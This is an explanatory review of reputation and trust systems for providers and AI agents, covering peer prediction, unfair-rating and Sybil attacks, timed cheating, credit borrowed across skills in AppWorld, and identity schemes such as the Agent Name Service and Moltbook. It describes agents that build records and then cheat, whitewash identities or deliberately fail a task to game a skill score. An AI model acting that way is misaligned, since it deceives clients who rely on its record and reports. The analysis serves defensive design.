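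Paying witnesses for agreeing with each other does not work. If a provider has an excellent record, a client that receives a botched table will still expect the next client to be satisfied, and will earn more by reporting that it was satisfied too. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) avoid this problem in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* with a method called peer prediction. The service uses each witness's report to forecast what another witness will say, then pays the first witness according to how accurate the forecast is.

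In their example, a product is equally likely to be of high or low quality. A high-quality product gives a good experience 85% of the time and a low-quality one 45% of the time. After a good experience, the chance that the next person also has one is 71%. After a bad experience it is 54%. The service pays the natural logarithm of the probability that its forecast gave to what the other witness actually reported:

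| Witness reports | Other witness reports good | Other witness reports bad |
|---|---|---|
| Good | ln 0.71 = −0.34 | ln 0.29 = −1.24 |
| Bad | ln 0.54 = −0.62 | ln 0.46 = −0.78 |

A witness that had a bad experience expects the other witness to report "good" with probability 0.54. Reporting "bad" therefore earns it an average of 0.54 × (−0.62) + 0.46 × (−0.78), or −0.69. Reporting "good" earns −0.75, so the honest report earns more even though the other witness is more likely to say "good". The service can add a constant to make the payments positive and scale them up to make them worthwhile, and honesty remains the best choice.

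This result holds only if the other witnesses are honest. As the table shows, if all witnesses agree to always report "good", each earns −0.34 every time, compared with an average of −0.63 when everyone tells the truth. Witnesses can therefore earn more by coordinating, while giving the service no information. Honest reporting is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no witness gains by departing from it alone, but it is not the only one.

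The scheme has other limits. The gap between −0.69 and −0.75 is small, so a modest bribe from a provider could outweigh it unless the service scales up the payments. The service must also know the probabilities in the example or estimate them from past reports. Miller and colleagues add that rating sellers is harder than rating products, because a seller can deliberately vary its quality so that one client's experience no longer predicts the next client's.

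### Attacks that adapt to the filter

A liar that knows how a filter works can adapt to it. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested this on the majority filter, TRAVOS, iCLUB and a "personalised" model in *Robustness of Trust Models and Combinations for Handling Unfair Ratings*. iCLUB groups witnesses by the similarity of their ratings and keeps those in the client's own group, but falls back on the majority when the client has too little experience. The personalised model weights each witness by its agreement with the client and with the majority, and relies more on the client's own experience as that experience grows.

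The simulated market had 20 clients and 20 providers, half of them dishonest, and ran for 100 days. One honest and one dishonest provider competed for half of all the trade, and the liars worked for the dishonest one. They used three strategies:

- Constant: always praise dishonest providers and criticise honest ones.
- Camouflage: rate the smaller providers truthfully at first to build up trust, then lie.
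- Whitewashing: post one false rating, then return the next day under a new account.

Zhang and colleagues ran each strategy with 6 liars among the 20 clients and again with 14, and called the 14-liar versions Sybil attacks. Their measure subtracts the dishonest competitor's sales from the honest one's, then divides by the number of purchases honest clients were expected to make from the two. A result of 1 means that honest clients always chose the honest provider, and −1 means that they always chose the dishonest one. Results can fall slightly outside this range because of random variation. The table gives averages over 50 runs.

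| Model | Constant, 6 liars | Camouflage, 6 | Whitewashing, 6 | Constant, 14 | Camouflage, 14 | Whitewashing, 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority filter | 0.84 | 0.87 | −0.48 | −0.98 | −0.63 | −0.60 |
| iCLUB | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.81 | −0.09 | 0.95 | −0.16 |
| TRAVOS | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.66 | −0.60 | −1.00 |
| Personalised | 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.67 | −1.00 |
| TRAVOS, then majority filter | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.91 | −0.57 | 0.98 |
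| TRAVOS, then iCLUB | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Personalised, then majority filter | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Personalised, then iCLUB | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

No single model withstood all six attacks. Whitewashing defeated the majority filter with only six liars. Honest clients have long records, which make their curves narrow, so the combined score easily falls in the tails. An account with one rating has such a wide curve that almost any score is consistent with it. The filter therefore began to discard honest witnesses and keep the liars, and the dishonest provider's total sales overtook its competitor's around day 45.

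TRAVOS and the personalised model went from nearly perfect to completely wrong when the whitewashers became a majority, because neither had enough history with the new accounts to discount them heavily. Zhang and colleagues give an example with 14 liars weighted at 0.4 and 6 honest witnesses weighted at 0.6, each giving one rating. The honest provider scores 0.41 and the dishonest one 0.59. With weights of 0.1 and 0.9, the honest provider would score 0.73 and the dishonest one 0.27.

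The combinations in the lower half of the table use those small differences in weight. They first calculate each witness's trustworthiness, then remove everyone below 0.5, so a liar at 0.4 has no influence, and finally apply a filter to the remaining ratings. Three of the four combinations resisted every attack. The exception was TRAVOS followed by the majority filter, because TRAVOS gave camouflaged liars slightly more than 0.5 and so did not remove them. The order also matters. When the majority filter came first, it removed honest witnesses before the weighting could help, and the result was negative for whitewashing and for all three attacks with 14 liars.

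These figures are good evidence that the single models fail, since one successful attack is enough to show that, but weaker evidence that the combinations are safe. Zhang and colleagues designed the combinations after studying these six attacks, and did not test liars that aim to stay just above the 0.5 cutoff. Jie Zhang, a co-author, also helped to create the personalised model. The test varied only how witnesses cheat, and the providers followed no strategy of their own.

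### The worst that liars can do

Testing more attacks can't rule out a stronger one. Wang, Muller and colleagues (2015), in *Using Information Theory to Improve the Robustness of Trust Systems*, instead calculated how much a client could learn from reports if liars chose the most damaging strategy. In their model, a witness has had n jobs with a provider and is honest with probability p, and the client knows both numbers. They proved that liars can make the reports completely uninformative only if

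p ≤ 1/(n + 1)

A witness who has seen n jobs can report n + 1 possible records, from no successes to n, and the threshold is reached when 1/(n + 1) of the witnesses are honest. At that point, if the liars pick at random among the false records, the client sees each record equally often whatever happened. If fewer witnesses are honest, the liars must sometimes tell the truth to keep the reports uninformative. For witnesses with one job each, the threshold is one half, which matches the usual intuition about majorities. For ten jobs it is 1/11, so reports can remain useful even when nearly nine in ten witnesses lie.

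Sen and Sajja's liars always report the opposite of the truth. This is a poor strategy against a client that knows about it, because if everyone lied this way, the client could reverse every report and learn the truth.

Practical filters extract less information than the theorem shows is available. TRAVOS and two other models, BLADE and MET, gave inaccurate estimates under the worst-case attack. Wang and colleagues did better with a method that interprets each report by assuming the worst-case strategy, and their method also outperformed the three models against a range of weaker attacks. But a client in an open market may know neither p nor n, and a liar that invents twenty jobs also misreports n.

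Wang, Muller and colleagues applied the same approach to coordinated liars in *Quantifying Robustness of Trust Systems against Collusive Unfair Rating Attacks* (2015). Suppose 30 witnesses each hold a good or bad opinion of a provider, with equal probability, and 10 of them are liars. The witnesses' true opinions together contain 30 bits of information. The best independent attack leaves the client 4.38 of those bits, and the best coordinated attack leaves 4.34. Since up to ten reports could be false, about 53 million sets of true opinions are possible, and the coordinated liars make them all equally likely. With 20 liars, only 0.03 bits remain.

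Coordination is enough to defeat peer prediction, but it adds surprisingly little here because this calculation assumes the client already knows how many liars there are. Wang and colleagues suspect that the main benefit of coordination is to hide the group's size and membership. They also found that designers had tested their systems against attacks far weaker than the strongest possible, mostly plain ballot stuffing and consistent lying. *Information Theoretical Analysis of Unfair Rating Attacks under Subjectivity* found that systems are also less robust when ratings are subjective, which matters for data cleaning if honest clients differ on what counts as a usable table.

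Recent surveys still treat false reports as a serious weakness. *Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing* (2025) describes collusion as common and particularly hard to detect, and *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (2026) lists false identities, collusion and fake reviews as vulnerabilities of reputation-based models. *ReputationChain* (2026), a design for supply chains, limits how much repeated ratings between the same two parties can count. Its simulations measure the share of malicious participants that reach a high score and the share of honest newcomers that the system wrongly leaves below its trust threshold. The older tests of filters seldom measured how often honest participants were wrongly distrusted, but a client that discounts every unknown witness or provider will discount honest ones too.

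## Providers that behave well first and cheat later

Filters for false reports do not help against a provider whose good reports are accurate. Provider C can spend $30 on careful work or almost nothing on a cosmetic edit. It can build an excellent record by doing careful work, then cheat only when the gain is large.

### When cheating pays

Let G be the extra money that a provider makes by cheating on the current job. Let V be the value, at the time of the next job, of continuing with a good record, and W the value of whatever the provider can still earn once clients know that it cheated. If δ is again the value today of a dollar from the next job, cheating pays when

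G > δ × (V − W)

For C, G is $30. If δ is 0.9, an endless run of honest jobs at $10 profit each is worth 10/(1 − 0.9), or $100, when the next job arrives, and $90 today. If nobody hires C again after one botched table, W is zero and cheating would leave C $60 worse off overall.

A provider can gain more by choosing when to cheat. It gains more from cheating on a large job, and if reports are delayed, it can cheat many times before other clients find out. If it plans to leave the market, its reputation there has no future value to it. If it can return under a new name, it can earn more after cheating than it could under its old one.

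### Small jobs first, then a large one

As an example of value imbalance, suppose C cleans twenty $40 tables honestly, then accepts a $2,000 job that would cost it $1,500 to do properly. It only reformats the dates and keeps the $1,500, far more than the $90 that its record protects. If every job counts equally, the beta formula lowers C's score only from 0.95 to 0.91, so C probably also keeps most of its future income.

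Weighting each job by its price would lower C's score more sharply after the $2,000 failure, but it would not protect the client who lost that money. C's score was 0.95 under either method when the client made its choice, and would drop to 21/72, or 0.29, only after the failure was counted as fifty $40 failures. To protect itself, the client needs to compare the size of the job with the income C puts at risk by cheating. Under the assumptions above, the income at risk from C's record on $40 jobs deters cheating only on jobs priced at up to $120, where cheating saves C $90.

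Weighting by value also makes scores less stable. Provider A, which fails one time in ten despite careful work, could lose its good score by failing one large job. A strict limit on job size holds back honest providers, which must complete many small jobs before anyone offers them a large one.

### Cheating before the first report arrives

Suppose C handles ten tables a day and clients take 14 days to discover a bad one. C can then cheat on 140 jobs before its score changes. To see when this pays, let δ now be the value today of a dollar earned tomorrow, and let L be the delay in days. C can earn $400 a day for L days by cheating and nothing afterwards, or $100 a day for as long as it stays in business. Honesty pays when

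400 × (1 − δ^L) ≤ 100, which means δ^L ≥ 0.75

δ has to be at least 0.75 with a delay of one day, and at least 0.98 with a delay of 14 days. If δ reflects only the chance that C will still be in business the next day, honesty is worthwhile with the 14-day delay only if C expects to last about 49 days, compared with four days for the one-day delay.

A software agent may gain even more from cheating, because cosmetic edits need little computing and C could accept more jobs while it cheats. If it found ten times as many clients during those 14 days, C would earn more by staying honest only if it expected to stay in business for about 550 days.

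Halving the delay roughly halves the time that C must expect to stay in business. But clients can report sooner only if they check sooner, and a quick look at a cleaned table is likely to miss wrong merges that become obvious when letters reach the wrong customers. A market can instead limit how many jobs with unknown results each provider can have at once. A limit of 20 caps C's takings at $800, but with a 14-day delay it also limits an honest provider to about 1.4 jobs a day.

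### Leaving the market

A provider that has decided to stop trading gains nothing from a good record after its last job. If C plans to close on a certain day, it does best by working honestly until 14 days before that day and then cheating on every job. This earns it an extra $4,200, and the first complaint arrives as it leaves. If clients knew the closing date, they would stop hiring C before the final two weeks, which would give C a reason to start cheating even earlier.

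Neither faster reports nor better scoring removes this incentive completely, because C has no later jobs to lose when it cheats on its last one. A deposit can remove it if C forfeits the money for cheating and cannot withdraw it until the last reports are in. If cheating were always detected, the deposit would have to be at least $4,200, which is six weeks of honest profit and may be more than a new provider has.

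### Five trust systems under attack

*Smart Cheaters Do Prosper* (Kerr and Cohen, 2009) tested strategies of this kind in a simulated market with 100 buyers and 750 sellers. Of the sellers, 250 were honest, 250 cheated at random half the time, and 250 followed the strategy under test. Honest sellers made a profit of 25% of the price. Buyers paid in advance and found out after 14 days whether the seller had cheated. A seller that cheated delivered nothing and kept the whole price, so it could match an honest seller's profit by cheating on a quarter as many sales.

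Two of the five systems were the beta system and TRAVOS. In a third, by Tran and Cohen, buyers learn only from their own purchases. In a fourth, by Yu and Singh, buyers with too little experience ask their neighbours, who may refer them to others. The fifth, Kerr and Cohen's Basic Trunits, requires a seller to hold enough "trust units" to cover the value of each sale. The market operator locks those units until the buyer reports, and the seller gets them back with a few more if it was honest or loses them if it cheated.

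The sellers that exploited reporting delay were honest for 45 days, cheated for 15, then abandoned their accounts and opened new ones. Those that exploited value imbalance were honest on small sales and cheated on large ones, while keeping a minimum ratio of honest to dishonest sales. In the table, 100% means a cheating seller earned as much as an honest one over the second half of a 1,000-day run.

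| System | Random cheating | Reporting delay | Value imbalance | Combined attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and Cohen | 122% | 139% | 146% | 6,765% |
| Beta | 63% | 59% | 126% | 288% |
| TRAVOS | 58% | 74% | 225% | 613% |
| Yu and Singh | 82% | 270% | 200% | 723% |
| Basic Trunits | 0% | 101% | 35% | 578% |

Random cheating was less profitable than honesty in every system except Tran and Cohen's, which suits markets where buyers meet the same sellers repeatedly. The planned strategies did much better. Against the beta system, sellers who exploited value imbalance made 26% more profit than honest sellers, despite 20% lower sales. These figures imply that about a fifth of their sales, by value, were fraudulent.

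TRAVOS did worse than the beta system here, although it uses the same formula. Kerr and Cohen suggest two reasons. Buyers that had stopped consulting witnesses missed the witnesses' warnings when a seller began to cheat, and discounting unproven witnesses slowed learning in a market where every witness was honest.

The beta system and TRAVOS withstood the reporting-delay attack after its first cycle because by then buyers knew some reliable sellers and preferred them to new accounts. Basic Trunits limited value imbalance by tying each gain or loss of units to the price of the sale. But it gave every new account a starting supply of units, which sellers could use to cheat before opening another account.

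In the combined attack, each cheating seller opened several accounts and used a different strategy on each. The seller did not need to know which trust system the market used, because the accounts that failed just attracted no buyers. Much of the profit probably came from cheap new accounts. Sellers that only opened an account, cheated and abandoned it earned at least 2.3 times an honest seller's profit in every system. Kerr and Cohen left out another attack, in which a seller lists the same goods under many accounts, because it was so successful alone that it would have obscured the other results.

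The simulation favoured the systems because buyers reported truthfully and saw every other buyer's reports, and because the cheats used arbitrary, untuned settings. However, a third of the sellers were strategic cheats, which may be more than in a real market. The figures come from one run per system, although Kerr and Cohen say that results varied little between runs. They described the planned exit as extremely difficult to combat but did not test it separately.

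### Why earlier tests were too kind

Designers had mostly tested their systems against sellers that cheated at random, with the same probability each day. Trust scores rely on past behaviour to predict future behaviour, and in such a market it does so well. Yu, Shen and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey of Multi-Agent Trust Management Systems*, found that many researchers built their own simulations. They also list simplifying assumptions that some models make. One is that a client knows the result as soon as a job ends, so a simulation built on it cannot include reporting delays. Another is that a provider's properties help to predict its future behaviour, which is false for a provider about to leave.

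A shared test could have exposed these weaknesses. Fullam, Klos and colleagues proposed one in *A specification of the Agent Reputation and Trust (ART) testbed* because researchers had produced many trust models without common benchmarks. Three international competitions used it between 2006 and 2008, according to Carbo and Molina-Lopez (2010) in *An extension of a fuzzy reputation agent trust model (AFRAS)*. Each competing agent appraised paintings for $100 apiece and knew some artistic eras better than others. It could buy a competitor's opinion of a painting for $10 or rating of another agent for $1. More accurate appraisals brought more clients, and the agent with the most money at the end won.

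The competition therefore measured how well an agent ran an appraisal business, and judging other agents was only part of that. Carbo and Molina-Lopez distinguish an agent's trust model, with which it forms opinions of others, from its trust strategy, with which it decides how to use those opinions. An agent's final balance depended on both, and on how much it spent on its own appraisals.

The 2006 winner, from the University of Southampton, beat 16 other entrants and made 28% more profit than the runner-up. *The ART of IAM*, by its designers Teacy, Huynh and colleagues, reports that it never bought a rating, because ratings had no agreed meaning beyond being a number from 0 to 1 and because, with five agents in each game, it could soon judge the others from its own experience. It succeeded mainly by estimating how accurate each competitor's opinions were, buying almost all of them from one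 accurate competitor, and weighting them well. No finalist spent much more than 1% of its costs on ratings. The records also show that agents delivered more opinions than they were paid for. If every agent had paid in full, the Southampton agent would still have won, but by only about 4%.

The ART testbed could not have revealed value imbalance because every appraisal had the same price. Kerr and Cohen rejected it for that reason and because each agent both bought and sold opinions, which made it hard to isolate the effect of a selling strategy. In a second paper that year, Kerr and Cohen (2009) proposed turning their own simulated market into a testbed.

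### Why reputations fade when results are noisy

A provider can also cheat on a regular share of its jobs instead of all at once. Suppose C alternates between careful work, which succeeds nine times in ten, and cosmetic edits. Its tables are then usable 45% of the time, just above the retailer's break-even point, so a client with no better option keeps hiring it. C averages $25 a job instead of $10. In *Towards Con-resistant Trust Models for Distributed Agent Systems*, Salehi-Abari and White attribute many models' weakness against such cycles to their separate updates for good and bad feedback.

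A theorem in Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, shows that a related problem remains even when clients interpret the record perfectly. In their model, a long-lived provider serves a succession of clients who each hire it once. The provider may be committed, meaning that it always works carefully, or normal, meaning that it does whatever earns it the most. Its reputation is the probability, in clients' minds, that it is committed. The theorem has three conditions:

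- Every result can follow any action, so careful work sometimes looks bad and a cosmetic edit sometimes looks good.
- Clients could work out, from a long enough run of results, which action a provider was repeating.
- Clients have one best response to a committed provider, and a normal provider facing that response would prefer to cheat.

If these conditions hold and the provider is in fact normal, then in every Nash equilibrium its reputation falls to zero in the long run with probability one.

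The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that a normal provider's reputation settled above zero. Clients would then have stopped learning from its results, which is possible only if they expect a normal provider to behave like a committed one. They would therefore trust it fully whatever the latest result was. But then the provider would lose almost nothing by cheating, so it would cheat, and clients' expectations would be wrong.

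The beta formula illustrates why one lapse does so little harm to a provider with a long record, although the clients who use it are less sophisticated than those in the theorem. If a provider has eight good jobs and two bad ones, one more bad job lowers its score by 0.06. If it has 800 good jobs and 200 bad ones, the drop is less than 0.001. A provider with a long record is therefore freer to cheat, even though clients have more information about its past.

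The theorem does not establish when a provider will lose its reputation, and earlier work by Fudenberg and Levine shows that a sufficiently patient provider can initially profit from its reputation almost as much as a committed one would. Some cooperation can also continue after the reputation is gone. In an example from the paper, a provider earns 2 by working carefully for a trusting client, 3 by cheating that client and 1 by cheating a wary one. Suppose good results follow careful work 90% of the time and cheating 20% of the time. A patient provider that everyone knows to be normal can average about 1.86, because clients respond to bad results by trusting it less. In the simplest equilibrium of this kind, though, it works carefully only half the time.

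Each condition also suggests a way to make a reputation last. If clients could observe the work perfectly, one lapse would expose the provider, and a permanent reputation would be possible. If payment terms made careful work the best choice even on a single job, the third condition would no longer hold. Cripps and colleagues recommend models in which clients' uncertainty is continually renewed, for example because the provider's type can change. Replacing the model behind an agent would be such a change. A forgetting factor has a similar effect, because each new result still matters. A permanent badge for past service has the opposite effect, because the provider keeps it whatever it does next.

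### Credit borrowed from another skill

Providers can also build a record on an easy kind of work and use it to win a harder kind. Keeping a separate score for each skill seems to prevent this, but most agents will have few results in most skills. Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, examined a compromise that borrows evidence from related skills. They estimate an agent's ability in a skill by averaging its scores in that skill and related ones, counting each job in a related skill as β of a job. When β is 0, the agent has a separate score for each skill, and when β is 1 for every pair of skills, it has one overall score.

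In simulations with 12 agents and four skills, borrowing helped when agents differed greatly, results were scarce and skills were related. Xia and Wang measured regret, the average gap in true competence between the best agent for a skill and the agent that the score selected. With one result per agent and skill, borrowing reduced regret from 0.176 to 0.107. A β of about 0.1 gave nearly all of the benefit. When skills were unrelated, borrowing at a fixed rate made choices slightly worse.

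They then looked at published results for 14 language-model agents on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps. One combination of model and software was best at phone tasks, another at payments and a third at music. Using the best overall agent for everything gave a success rate of 48.8%, and choosing the best agent for each app raised it to 54.2%.

This gain may be partly luck. Xia and Wang picked the winners and scored them on the same results, so choosing by skill could not have scored worse. On the average score, which also counts partial success, the gain was 0.04 with 24 results per agent and skill, between 0.06 and 0.09 in subsets with 9 to 12, and 0.01 in a harder set with about 48. They attribute the differences to how closely the skills were related, but chance would also produce larger apparent gains where there are fewer results.

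Borrowing also lets an attacker transfer credit. Suppose an agent has completed B note-taking tasks with a perfect score of 1 and has never attempted a phone task. Its estimated score for phone tasks is

(β × B × 1) / (β × B) = 1

β and B cancel out, so one easy task is enough. In a test on the AppWorld results, such an agent took the phone tasks from the best honest agent and raised regret from 0 to 0.94. Limiting the number of easy tasks, reducing β, and setting β from the measured correlation between skills all failed to help. The last failed because ability at note-taking and phone tasks was correlated among the honest agents.

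The attack needs so few easy tasks partly because the formula has no starting value. With the beta formula's starting value and a β of 0.1, one easy task would give a phone score of only 0.52, and the attacker would need 80 easy tasks to reach 0.9. The regret of 0.94 also applies to the choice made before any phone results come in. For an attacker with 24 easy successes, the first failed phone task would lower its phone score from 1 to 0.71, too low to stay ahead in this test. It would win many tasks only if reports were slow or it could keep returning under new names.

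Xia and Wang's remedy is to ignore related skills until an agent has attempted the skill itself, which brought regret back to 0. An attacker can get round this by deliberately failing one phone task, after which it needed 64 easy tasks to win the phone work. The rule also stops honest agents from benefiting from borrowed credit when they are new to a skill, which is when they need it most.

Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) propose a stricter separation in *AgentReputation* but have not yet tested it experimentally. Each agent would have a separate record for each kind of work, and results would count for more if they were checked more rigorously. In their example, one agent has completed 500 debugging jobs with a 92% success rate, and ten security audits that only automated scanners checked. Another has completed 30 audits with an 85% success rate according to expert reviewers. The second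 agent would get the audit of a program that controls $10 million. An agent with little record in a skill might have to put up more collateral or start with low-risk test jobs, and the same would apply each time it took up a new kind of work.

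## Tying an agent to a lasting identity

Every record of an agent's conduct is tied to a name. The record misleads clients if someone else can use the name, if the agent can drop it after cheating, or if the agent can hold several names at once.

Cryptography protects against impersonation. An agent can create a pair of keys, keeping the private one secret and giving the public one to everybody. It signs messages with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. The public key, or a short code computed from it, can then serve as a name that only the holder of the private key can use. But an agent can easily create thousands of these names in a few seconds, so keys alone don't prevent whitewashing or Sybil attacks. Scoring methods can't fully make up for this, since enough unknown accounts can mislead even TRAVOS.

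### Why false identities are hard to rule out

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) shows that, under realistic conditions, strangers on a network cannot prove they are separate parties without a central authority to vouch for them. A client sees only names. Without an authority, it must either test whether the names belong to separate parties or rely on others to vouch for them, and both methods fail under those conditions.

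The only direct way to prove that two names belong to different parties is for their holders to do something that one party could not do alone. A client might send each name a puzzle with a deadline, such as finding a number that produces a run of zeros when a scrambling function combines it with a random value. Each extra zero doubles the work, but checking an answer takes a single step.

The puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest agent, so an attacker with 100 times that agent's computing power can solve 100 puzzles and hold 100 names. The client also has to test everyone at the same time. If it tests agents as they arrive and each puzzle takes a minute, even an attacker with the weakest machine can collect 1,440 names a day. Storage tests partly avoid this problem, because the client can keep asking for pieces of the data it sent. But the data must fill most of each agent's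 storage, which leaves little room for other work.

Vouching has similar weaknesses. Suppose a client accepts any newcomer that five accepted agents vouch for. An attacker that gets five names accepted can use them to vouch for any number of others. If honest agents run their tests at different times, an attacker with a single weak machine can present a different name to each group of five. With 1,000 honest agents, it can get 200 names accepted this way.

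Without an authority, a network can exclude false identities only if everyone has nearly equal resources, everyone tests everyone else simultaneously, and each identity must be vouched for by more participants than there are cheats. Douceur considered these conditions unrealistic for a large system. They look even less realistic for a market in which some agents run on a laptop and others in a data centre.

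The result is hard to escape because it holds even in a model that favours the defender, where every message arrives and nobody can jam the network. However, it concerns the creation of false identities, not the harm they do, which some scoring methods try to limit. It also doesn't guarantee that an authority would succeed. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur offered no method for ensuring that an authority gives each party only one identity.

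Some systems implicitly depend on an authority. Douceur's examples include names based on internet addresses, domain names and keys built into hardware, all of which rely on an organisation to issue them. A change in that organisation's rules can weaken the system.

### What free names cost honest newcomers

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) studies what happens when anyone can change names for free. In its game, players from a large population meet in random pairs each round. If both cooperate, each earns 1. If one cheats, the cheater earns 2 and the other loses 1. If both cheat, neither earns anything. After each round, a share α of the players leaves and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see the full history of every name.

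Everyone can cooperate when names are permanent, because players can punish a cheat in the next round. But if new names are free, a cheat can avoid punishment by returning as a newcomer. To prevent this, established players have to treat newcomers badly enough that nobody wants to become one again. In Friedman and Resnick's version, newcomers "pay their dues" by cooperating even though established players sometimes cheat them.

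Suppose that 10% of players leave each round, and let d be the chance that an established player cheats a newcomer. If mistakes are very rare, the expected earnings for one round are:

- newcomer: 1 − 2d × 0.9
- established player: 1 + d × 0.1

Established players earn 1.9d more per round than newcomers, on average. A player who cheats out of turn gains 1 now but has a 90% chance of staying for the next round, when it will earn 1.9d less. Cheating therefore brings no net gain when 0.9 × 1.9d is at least 1, so d must be at least 0.585. When d is 0.585, newcomers lose 0.05 on average in their first round, while established players earn 1.06.

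Average earnings across all players fall from 1 to about 0.95. The loss is α/(2 − α), where α is the share of players who leave each round, so it rises to 11% if a fifth leave. Free names could therefore be especially harmful in markets where owners create agents for one project and then discard them.

Friedman and Resnick proved that, in a large population where players sometimes make mistakes, no equilibrium does significantly better than one in which newcomers are distrusted. Players could instead welcome newcomers and all stop cooperating for good as soon as anyone cheats. In theory this threat keeps everyone honest, but a single mistake or one malicious player would end all cooperation.

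Dues can mean accepting lower prices, as new sellers on eBay may have to, or sending goods first, as newcomers who traded cards for the game *Magic* had to. Provider A would pay dues by cleaning its first table at a loss. In the model, arrangements like these, in which established players gain what newcomers give up, work better than starting newcomers on low-stakes jobs. But the model's players are all equally capable. When providers differ in quality that clients can't see, a small test job also helps clients judge a newcomer.

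A market could charge for each new name instead, but the right fee depends on how much participants value money. Suppose wealthy players value it a hundred times less than poorer ones. With 10% of players leaving each round, the fee would have to be about 111 to stop the wealthy players from cheating and rejoining. The poorer players, who expect to earn only 10 before they leave, would never join.

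### What each kind of identity proves

A market can connect an agent's key to something that is harder to replace.

| Connected to the agent | What a client learns | Who vouches for it | What another identity costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key alone | The same key holder is acting as before | Nobody | Almost nothing |
| Domain name | The operator controlled the domain when someone checked | A registration or certificate authority | The price of a domain; subdomains are usually free |
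| Decentralised identifier with credentials | Issuers have signed certain statements about the holder | Each issuer | Nothing for the identifier, but perhaps a lot for the credentials |
| Verified company | A particular company answers for the agent | A company register or credential issuer | Setting up another company |
| Verified person | A particular person answers for the agent | A government or identity service | Another person's documents or cooperation |

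A decentralised identifier (DID) is a name that its holder creates and controls with a key, without applying to a registrar. Others can learn little about the holder from a DID alone, so the holder adds verifiable credentials, which are signed statements from issuers.

Proof of personhood goes further by limiting each person to one root credential and requiring all of that person's agents to be linked to it. Reid and colleagues explain that a reputation system could then ignore endorsements that lead back to the same person. Existing methods rely on official documents, or on phone numbers and bank cards that required an identity check to obtain. These methods are hard to scale, and they don't stop an attacker who takes control of other people's agents, because each of those agents has a genuine identity.

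None of these methods certifies quality. Provider B could pass every one of these checks and still botch the table.

### Registering with the Agent Name Service

The Agent Name Service (ANS) connects an agent to a domain name. *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (2025) proposed the first version, and Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, published a revised draft in April 2026. If provider A's operator owns the domain "cleaning.example", a registration works as follows:

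1. The operator applies to a registration authority for a name that includes the domain and the agent's version number.
2. The registration authority checks that the operator controls the domain. It uses ACME, an automated procedure in which the applicant typically publishes a random code at the domain for the authority to find.
3. The registration authority issues two certificates. One comes from a public certificate authority and secures connections to the server. The other comes from a private certificate authority and confirms the identity of that version of the agent.
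4. The registration authority enters the registration in a public log that allows additions but no deletions.
5. A client that contacts the agent checks that the name matches the domain, that the registration is current and that the agent holds the right private key.

The registration authority also logs later events that affect the registration, so a client can check whether it is still current. But a client that relies on a saved proof of registration without checking the log could go on trusting an agent after its registration has ended.

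The 2025 paper also proposed that agents prove their abilities with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a claim is true without revealing the information behind it. Such a proof could show that B holds a certificate in data cleaning, but clients would still depend on whoever tested B. Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* describes the specifications as drafts and leaves applications to control what an identified agent may do.

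Sine (2026) argues in *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting* that ANS would let businesses see when an agent's owner or software has changed. He gives the example of a supplier that buys a company's purchasing agent, keeps its software and domain name, and nudges it to recommend the supplier's own products. However, the domain check could not reveal this sale, because the new owner controls the domain, and a software check could also miss it if the supplier changed only the agent's instructions. Clients would need a record of who owns the agent, and although ANS can include company identifiers, somebody has to update them after a sale.

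Domains are also cheap. Many cost around $10 a year, while provider C gains $30 from one cosmetic edit. C could buy a new domain after every botched table and still make money, as long as clients kept hiring newcomers at full price.

### Moltbook's 1.5 million agents

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, let people create agent accounts freely. Reid and colleagues cite it as evidence that people are fabricating identities, because security researchers found only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents.

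In *Hacking Moltbook*, the cloud security company Wiz reports finding an exposed database that listed Moltbook's agents and their owners, with an average of about 88 agents per owner. Anyone could register millions of agents with a simple program because the site did not limit the rate of registrations. It also could not check whether an "agent" was a person using a script.

The average may overstate how many agents a typical owner had. *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Gal Nagli, head of threat exposure at Wiz, said he had told his agent to register a million accounts. If all of these are in the total, they make up two thirds of it, and the other owners had about 29 agents each. Having many agents is also not necessarily dishonest. The figures are strong evidence that false identities were easy to create on Moltbook, but weak evidence of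 how often people used them to deceive others.

Moltbook also failed to prevent impersonation. The database contained a secret token for every agent, and anyone with an agent's token could post as that agent. An attacker could therefore take over an account with a high reputation instead of building a reputation. Wiz reported the problem, and Moltbook fixed it within hours.

### No widely trusted issuer

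In August 2026, Reid and colleagues judged that the standards for DIDs and credentials are mature but that no widely trusted issuer exists to make agents' credentials meaningful. They compare this with web encryption, which became nearly universal after Let's Encrypt began issuing free certificates automatically. No organisation has the authority or funding to do the same for agents. Commercial platforms can identify their own agents but have little reason to identify those that people run themselves.

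Revocation is also weak. An issuer has no reliable way to tell everyone who might check a credential that it has been withdrawn. Decentralised systems therefore issue short-lived credentials, which are inconvenient for long-running agents. A longer life leaves more time for abuse. If C handles ten tables a day and its credential lasts 30 days, it could use the credential for up to 300 more tables after the issuer decides to withdraw it.

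Reid and colleagues say that a reputation system in an open environment must resist Sybil attacks and correct for language models' tendency to give praise too much weight when they combine reports. They concluded that no deployed system met either requirement. This was an expert judgement based on earlier research and industry consultations, and they did not test each system. ANS by itself would not resist Sybil attacks, because one party can own many domains.

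### Who is developing the standards

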